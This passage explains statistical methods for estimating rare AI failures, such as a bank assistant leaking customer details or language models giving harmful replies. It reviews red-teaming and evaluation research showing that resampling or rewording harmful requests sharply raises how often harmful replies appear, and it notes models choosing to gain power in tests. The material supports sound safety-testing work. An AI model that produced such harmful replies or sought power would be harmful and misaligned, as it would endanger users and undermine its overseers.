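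The usual answer is the Good–Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German naval codes in the Second World War. If V₁ species have appeared exactly once in n observations, the estimated probability that the next observation is a new species is:

V₁/n

To see why, suppose that each observation belongs to one species and that species i has probability pᵢ. It appears exactly once in n observations with probability npᵢ(1−pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding these up gives the expected value of V₁, and dividing by n leaves:

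Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)^(n−1)

This is the probability that an observation belongs to a species absent from n−1 others. The estimator is therefore right on average for a sample of n−1 observations. For the actual sample of n, it is slightly too high on average, because the chance of finding a new species falls as the sample grows.

The overestimate can be much larger in software, because a single input runs many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains that the estimator then measures the expected *number* of new pieces, which can exceed one and so can't be used as a probability. In the paper's hypothetical program, the 100th input enters a long branch that no earlier input had reached. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21.

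Their remedy is to count the inputs that ran at least one such piece, instead of the pieces. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's. An engineer who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a threshold would have wasted about seven times as much testing time.

All this assumes that the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Many modern fuzzers, called greybox fuzzers, instead keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to generate more inputs. Suppose a bug appears only if the first four bytes of an input have particular values. A random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering it. A greybox fuzzer can keep an input with the right first byte and then search for the second. Once it has three, an alteration that gives the fourth byte a random value has one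 chance in 256 of triggering the bug, which is nearly 17 million times the chance a random input had at the start of the test.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may need a test orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level. This finding revises the more optimistic result in *STADS*, which reported good performance in a preliminary study of AFL, a fuzzer that adapts in this way. Böhme and colleagues propose new estimators that allow for the bias. When Lee and Böhme applied their own method to greybox fuzzing, its error was up to ten times smaller than the Good–Turing estimator's.

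A red team that builds on its partial successes resembles a greybox fuzzer. If it finds fewer new kinds of failure each week, the bank cannot assume that the trend will continue, because one new trick may make many related attacks possible. Applying these estimators to the assistant would be harder still, because almost every prompt runs the same code in a language model. The tester would have to sort replies into kinds instead, and the estimate would depend on how finely they were sorted. The estimate would also apply only to the next input from the same search, and a thief who starts from different prompts is running a different search with its own residual risk.

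## How can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

Suppose one ordinary message in a million makes the bank's assistant disclose another customer's details. A test of 10,000 messages would almost certainly find no failures, just as it would if the rate were one in a billion. Over 100 million messages, however, the first rate would produce about 100 disclosures, while the second would probably produce none. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such rates without waiting for failures, and each uses an assumption in place of the missing observations.

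### Why the error has to be relative

Dividing the standard error of an observed rate, √(p(1−p)/n), by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1−p)/(np))

When the failure probability p is small, the relative standard error of its estimate from n independent trials is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected failures, however small p is. That takes about 10,000 trials if p is 1%, and 100 million if p is one in a million.

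A common way to plan a test is to choose a fixed margin of error, such as 4 percentage points, and assume that p is 50% regardless of its likely size, which gives 600 trials. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) shows that if p is really 1 in 1,000, the 95% Wald interval from such a test contains p only 45% of the time. If p is 1 in 10,000, the interval contains it only 6% of the time.

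A much smaller fixed margin doesn't solve the problem. With a margin of 0.04 percentage points, the same method requires 6 million trials. Coverage is then at least 93% even when p is one in a million, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.04%, so its upper limit is 400 times the true rate. If p is 10%, the interval runs from 9.96% to 10.04%, which is far more precise than most decisions need.

McGrath and Burke instead set the margin as a fraction r of p, which gives:

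n = z²(1−p)/(r²p)

They recommend values of r between 0.1 and 0.5. For p = one in a million and 95% confidence, r = 0.1 requires about 380 million trials and r = 0.5 about 15 million. (The first figure is 3.8 times the 100 million above because a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors.) When they planned tests this way, the Wald interval's coverage stayed between 92.5% and 95.2% for every p they tried.

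The formula requires a guess at p before the test. If the bank guesses one in 100,000 and chooses r = 0.5, it will run 1.5 million trials. But if the true rate is one in a million, it will see 1.5 failures on average and has a 22% chance of seeing none. Haldane's inverse sampling avoids the guess but doesn't reduce the number of trials.

### Importance sampling

A tester who knows roughly where failures occur can look there more often and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. As before, let Q(x) be the share of ordinary messages that are x, and f(x) the probability that the assistant fails on x, so that p = Σ Q(x) f(x). The tester draws messages from another distribution, the proposal R(x), which contains more of the risky ones. Each failure then counts with a weight:

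w(x) = Q(x)/R(x)

If cᵢ is 1 when trial i fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

To see why this is unbiased, note that a trial draws message x with probability R(x) and then fails with probability f(x). The average of one term is therefore:

Σ R(x) × [Q(x)/R(x)] × f(x) = Σ Q(x) f(x) = p

The proposal cancels out, provided that R(x) is above zero for every message that can occur in ordinary use and cause a failure.

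Suppose 0.1% of ordinary messages mention someone else's account, the assistant fails on one in 1,000 of these, and it never fails on any other message. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. The tester runs 100,000 trials and draws 99% of them from the messages that mention another account. Each of these messages has a weight of 0.001/0.99, or about 0.00101. We expect 99 failures, which give an estimate of 99 × 0.00101/100,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need about a thousand times as many trials for the same precision.

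The variance of the estimate depends on the average of w²c, which is Σ Q(x)² f(x)/R(x). This is smallest when R(x) is proportional to Q(x)√f(x), so the best proposal favours risky messages but still includes less risky ones. Finding this proposal exactly would require already knowing f, but a rough prediction of f can still reduce the variance a great deal.

### A low estimate with a small error bar

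Now suppose the assistant has a second fault that nobody suspects. Nine in every million ordinary messages contain an unusual date format, and the assistant fails on all of them. The true failure rate is then ten in a million instead of one.

Only 1,000 of the 100,000 trials use messages that don't mention another account, so the test has a 99.1% chance of missing the date fault. If the test misses it, the tester reports a rate of about one in a million with a standard error of 10%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, and the true rate is far outside it.

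The estimate is still unbiased. In the other 0.9% of tests, at least one message with the unusual date appears. Its weight is 99.9, so a single such failure raises the estimate to about 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the many underestimates, but a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

The tester can't detect the problem from the standard error, which measures only the variation among the failures found. Importance sampling has made the estimate precise for one kind of failure without ruling out others. None of the 1,000 trials on other messages led to a disclosure, but the resulting upper bound on the failure rate for such messages is 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the reported estimate.

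### Testing learned agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to the adversarial testing of agents trained by trial and error. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell over. The tester could choose the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track.

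To find risky starting conditions, the researchers trained a program to predict the probability of failure. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid agent typically failed once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers therefore used data from earlier in the agents' training, when they failed more often.

To find a single failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions at random, kept those with higher predicted risk more often, and weighted the results to correct for this. The table shows how many episodes each task took. The search figures are medians for five agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within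 a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Agent | Find a failure, random | Find a failure, guided | Estimate the rate, random | Estimate the rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided search found failures with 198 times fewer episodes for the driving agent and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The reductions for estimation were much smaller, about 14-fold and 34-fold, because a search can stop at one failure of any kind, but an estimate has to account for all of them.

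The method also helped to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. Guided testing selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

All this assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk from some starting conditions, a limited test will often give too low an estimate. They argue that their estimates would have varied wildly if the predictor had badly neglected any kind of failure. They could check this because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester who needs importance sampling because they can't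 run that many episodes can't make the same check.

They also suggest running plain sampling alongside, and using its estimate instead if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. In the bank's example, 100,000 plain trials would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 10% if the estimate of one in a million were correct. A single failure would be a good reason to distrust that estimate, though too little data for a new one.

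### Rare outputs from random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with methods that don't need to find a single failure. The researchers fed random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) to three small language models with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random input, they estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. These events are harmless, but their true probabilities are known because the researchers measured them with 4.3 billion samples. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each method to about 65,000 samples.

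Two of the methods used importance sampling, drawing inputs from distributions that favoured those likely to produce the chosen token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal state. One of these fitted a normal curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, then calculated how often the gap would close.

The other method split each recorded internal state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the two parts are independent, an event that never occurred in the real samples can appear in the artificial ones at about the right rate. Any dependence between the parts biases the estimate, and using more samples doesn't remove the bias.

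Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ with a loss that depends only on its ratio to the true probability:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so the loss penalises underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. The table gives average losses.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
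|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens drawn independently | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens drawn jointly | 1.55 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the version that accounted for how tokens interact had the advantage in the largest model. The normal-curve method was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

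These scores probably overstate how well all the methods work. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester facing a new kind of failure would have no such probabilities to fit. The inputs were also artificial, and the models were tiny even by 2024 standards.

Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search for failures could be useful. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input with a given output. Importance sampling would find no inputs that produce that output, so it would estimate the probability as zero. But we can easily estimate the probability by treating every possible output as equally likely.

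### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how bad the worst of many thousands of prompts will be from a test of only a few hundred. Feng and colleagues had extrapolated to more attempts at the same requests, whereas this method extrapolates to new prompts. It starts with each prompt's own probability pᵢ of producing the harmful behaviour. These probabilities can distinguish prompts that a count of failures can't, such as two that have never failed but have probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion.

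The forecast relies on extreme-value theory. This theory does for the largest of many independent quantities what the central limit theorem does for their sum. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest tends towards one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel family applies once they have converted each probability into a score:

ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ)

For high enough scores, the share of prompts above a score ψ then falls exponentially as ψ rises, so its logarithm is a straight line:

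ln(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts in deployment, we expect the highest score to be near the level that only a share 1/n of prompts exceeds. Setting the left side to ln(1/n) gives:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Since a is negative, the forecast score rises with n. Converting it back to a probability shows that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks as a power of n.

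Suppose the bank tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁸. Moving from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% reduces the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces it by a quarter of its current value.

| Prompts in deployment | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
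|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The bank could make this forecast without having seen a single failure. But the result is sensitive to the few prompts used in the fit. If the riskiest prompt in the test had a probability of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be nearly a hundred times lower. (This example draws the line through only two points, while a fit to ten is somewhat steadier.)

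Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, for two Claude models and their base models. For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to only the ten highest.

| Forecast of the riskiest prompt | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
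|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The new method was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of forecasts, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes one forecast doesn't know which group it belongs to, and the method gives no confidence interval.

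Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A developer can compute this probability directly from the model, without sampling any replies, but it excludes harmful replies that are worded differently. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked the replies for a telling keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

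The method was also applied to undesirable choices that nobody had requested, such as choosing to gain power in a multiple-choice question. The instructions that set the model's role varied from trial to trial. Estimates of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for estimates based on a normal curve.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but nobody could check such a forecast before release. The straight line might bend beyond the data, as Butler and Finelli's line might have bent before the 23rd bug.

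### Rare replies to one prompt

The forecasting method needs a failure probability for every test prompt, and measuring a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replies needed by using importance sampling. The method keeps the prompt fixed and samples replies from a proposal, which is an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often.

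The weights are easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it can produce. If the original model would give a certain harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁹ and the altered version with probability 10⁻⁶, the reply counts as 0.001 of a failure. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies sampled, including the harmless ones.

Angell and colleagues first showed that testing only one reply per request can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, a judge found harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one reply judged harmful. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Some of the increase may be due to false alarms by the judge, which add up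 over 10,000 replies.

They then compared importance sampling with plain estimates from 10,000 replies per request. The two generally agreed, although importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. Importance sampling also worked for flattery and invented facts, two faults that can appear in answers to innocent questions. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

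The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest replies. Angell and colleagues left out every request for which the plain estimate was zero, so the smallest value they could check was 1 in 10,000. The method also produced estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which would take trillions of replies to check by plain sampling.

The method can blend the two models at each word so that the proposal can produce every reply the original model can. This satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate, as the bank's date fault did, but a harmful reply can still be too unlikely under the proposal to appear in any sample of practical size. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but an outside tester often lacks.

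A precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. The result supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence about requests on new subjects, because rewordings of the same request are not independent trials.

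### Adding up the harmful replies

Nazeri and colleagues object that none of these estimates comes with a guarantee. Their method also fixes the prompt, but searches for harmful replies instead of sampling them. It produces a bound that is certain, taking the judge's verdicts as given.

A language model builds a reply one token at a time, so the possible replies form a tree in which every branch has a known probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that reply. Different replies are mutually exclusive, so we can add their probabilities. If a search finds three harmful replies with probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, then:

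p ≥ 3.5 × 10⁻⁷

Any harmful replies the search missed can only make p larger. The search uses the model's internal state to decide which branches to explore first, and a poor choice lowers the bound but can't invalidate it.

The method saves work by assuming that a reply with a harmful beginning stays harmful however it continues. Once the judge flags a partial reply, the search counts the whole probability of that branch as harmful and stops exploring it. In most of the experiments the judge was a list of forbidden words, for which the assumption always holds, because nothing later in a reply can remove an earlier word. But a word list also flags a reply that mentions a forbidden word only to warn against it, so the bound is certain only under the judge's definition of harm.

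In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a search limited to 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the failure probability. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures, and its exact 95% interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. In another experiment, with Phi-4, the lower bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the exact upper limit was 26%, which is the limit for 12 replies without a failure.

A lower bound can show that a model is unacceptable. If the bank permits a failure rate of at most one in ten million for a prompt, a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ rules the model out. A lower bound can't show that a model is safe, because a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ also holds for a model that fails a quarter of the time. A search that finds nothing gives a bound of zero, which holds for every model. Searching for longer can only raise the bound, so a low value may mean that harmful replies are rare or that the search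 has not reached them.

We could get a guaranteed upper bound on p by adding up the probabilities of the *harmless* replies we find and subtracting the total from 1. To show that p is at most one in a million, we would have to find harmless replies that together make up 99.9999% of the probability. This might be possible for a prompt that the model almost always refuses in the same few words, but for most prompts the probability is spread over far more replies than any search could visit.

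### What each method can support

| Method | What is random | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling with an exact interval | Inputs and replies | Independent trials from the target distribution | Confidence bound |
| Importance sampling over situations (Uesato and colleagues) | Starting conditions and outcomes | The finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures | Estimate |
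| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | The proposal reaches the inputs that matter | Estimate |
| Recombined internal states (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Two parts of the internal state are independent | Estimate |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts and replies | The line continues, and later prompts resemble the test | Estimate |
| Importance sampling over replies (Angell and colleagues) | Replies to a fixed prompt | The altered model reaches all important harmful replies | Estimate |
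| Partial search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Replies to a fixed prompt | A harmful beginning stays harmful | Certain lower bound |

Every row also assumes that the judge is correct. Only plain sampling provides an upper bound with a known confidence level, and that bound can't fall below about 3/n. A high estimate from another method is a good reason for the bank to delay a release, because the bank can then test the suspect prompts directly. If the estimate is low, the bank has to support the assumption in the third column with evidence from outside the test.
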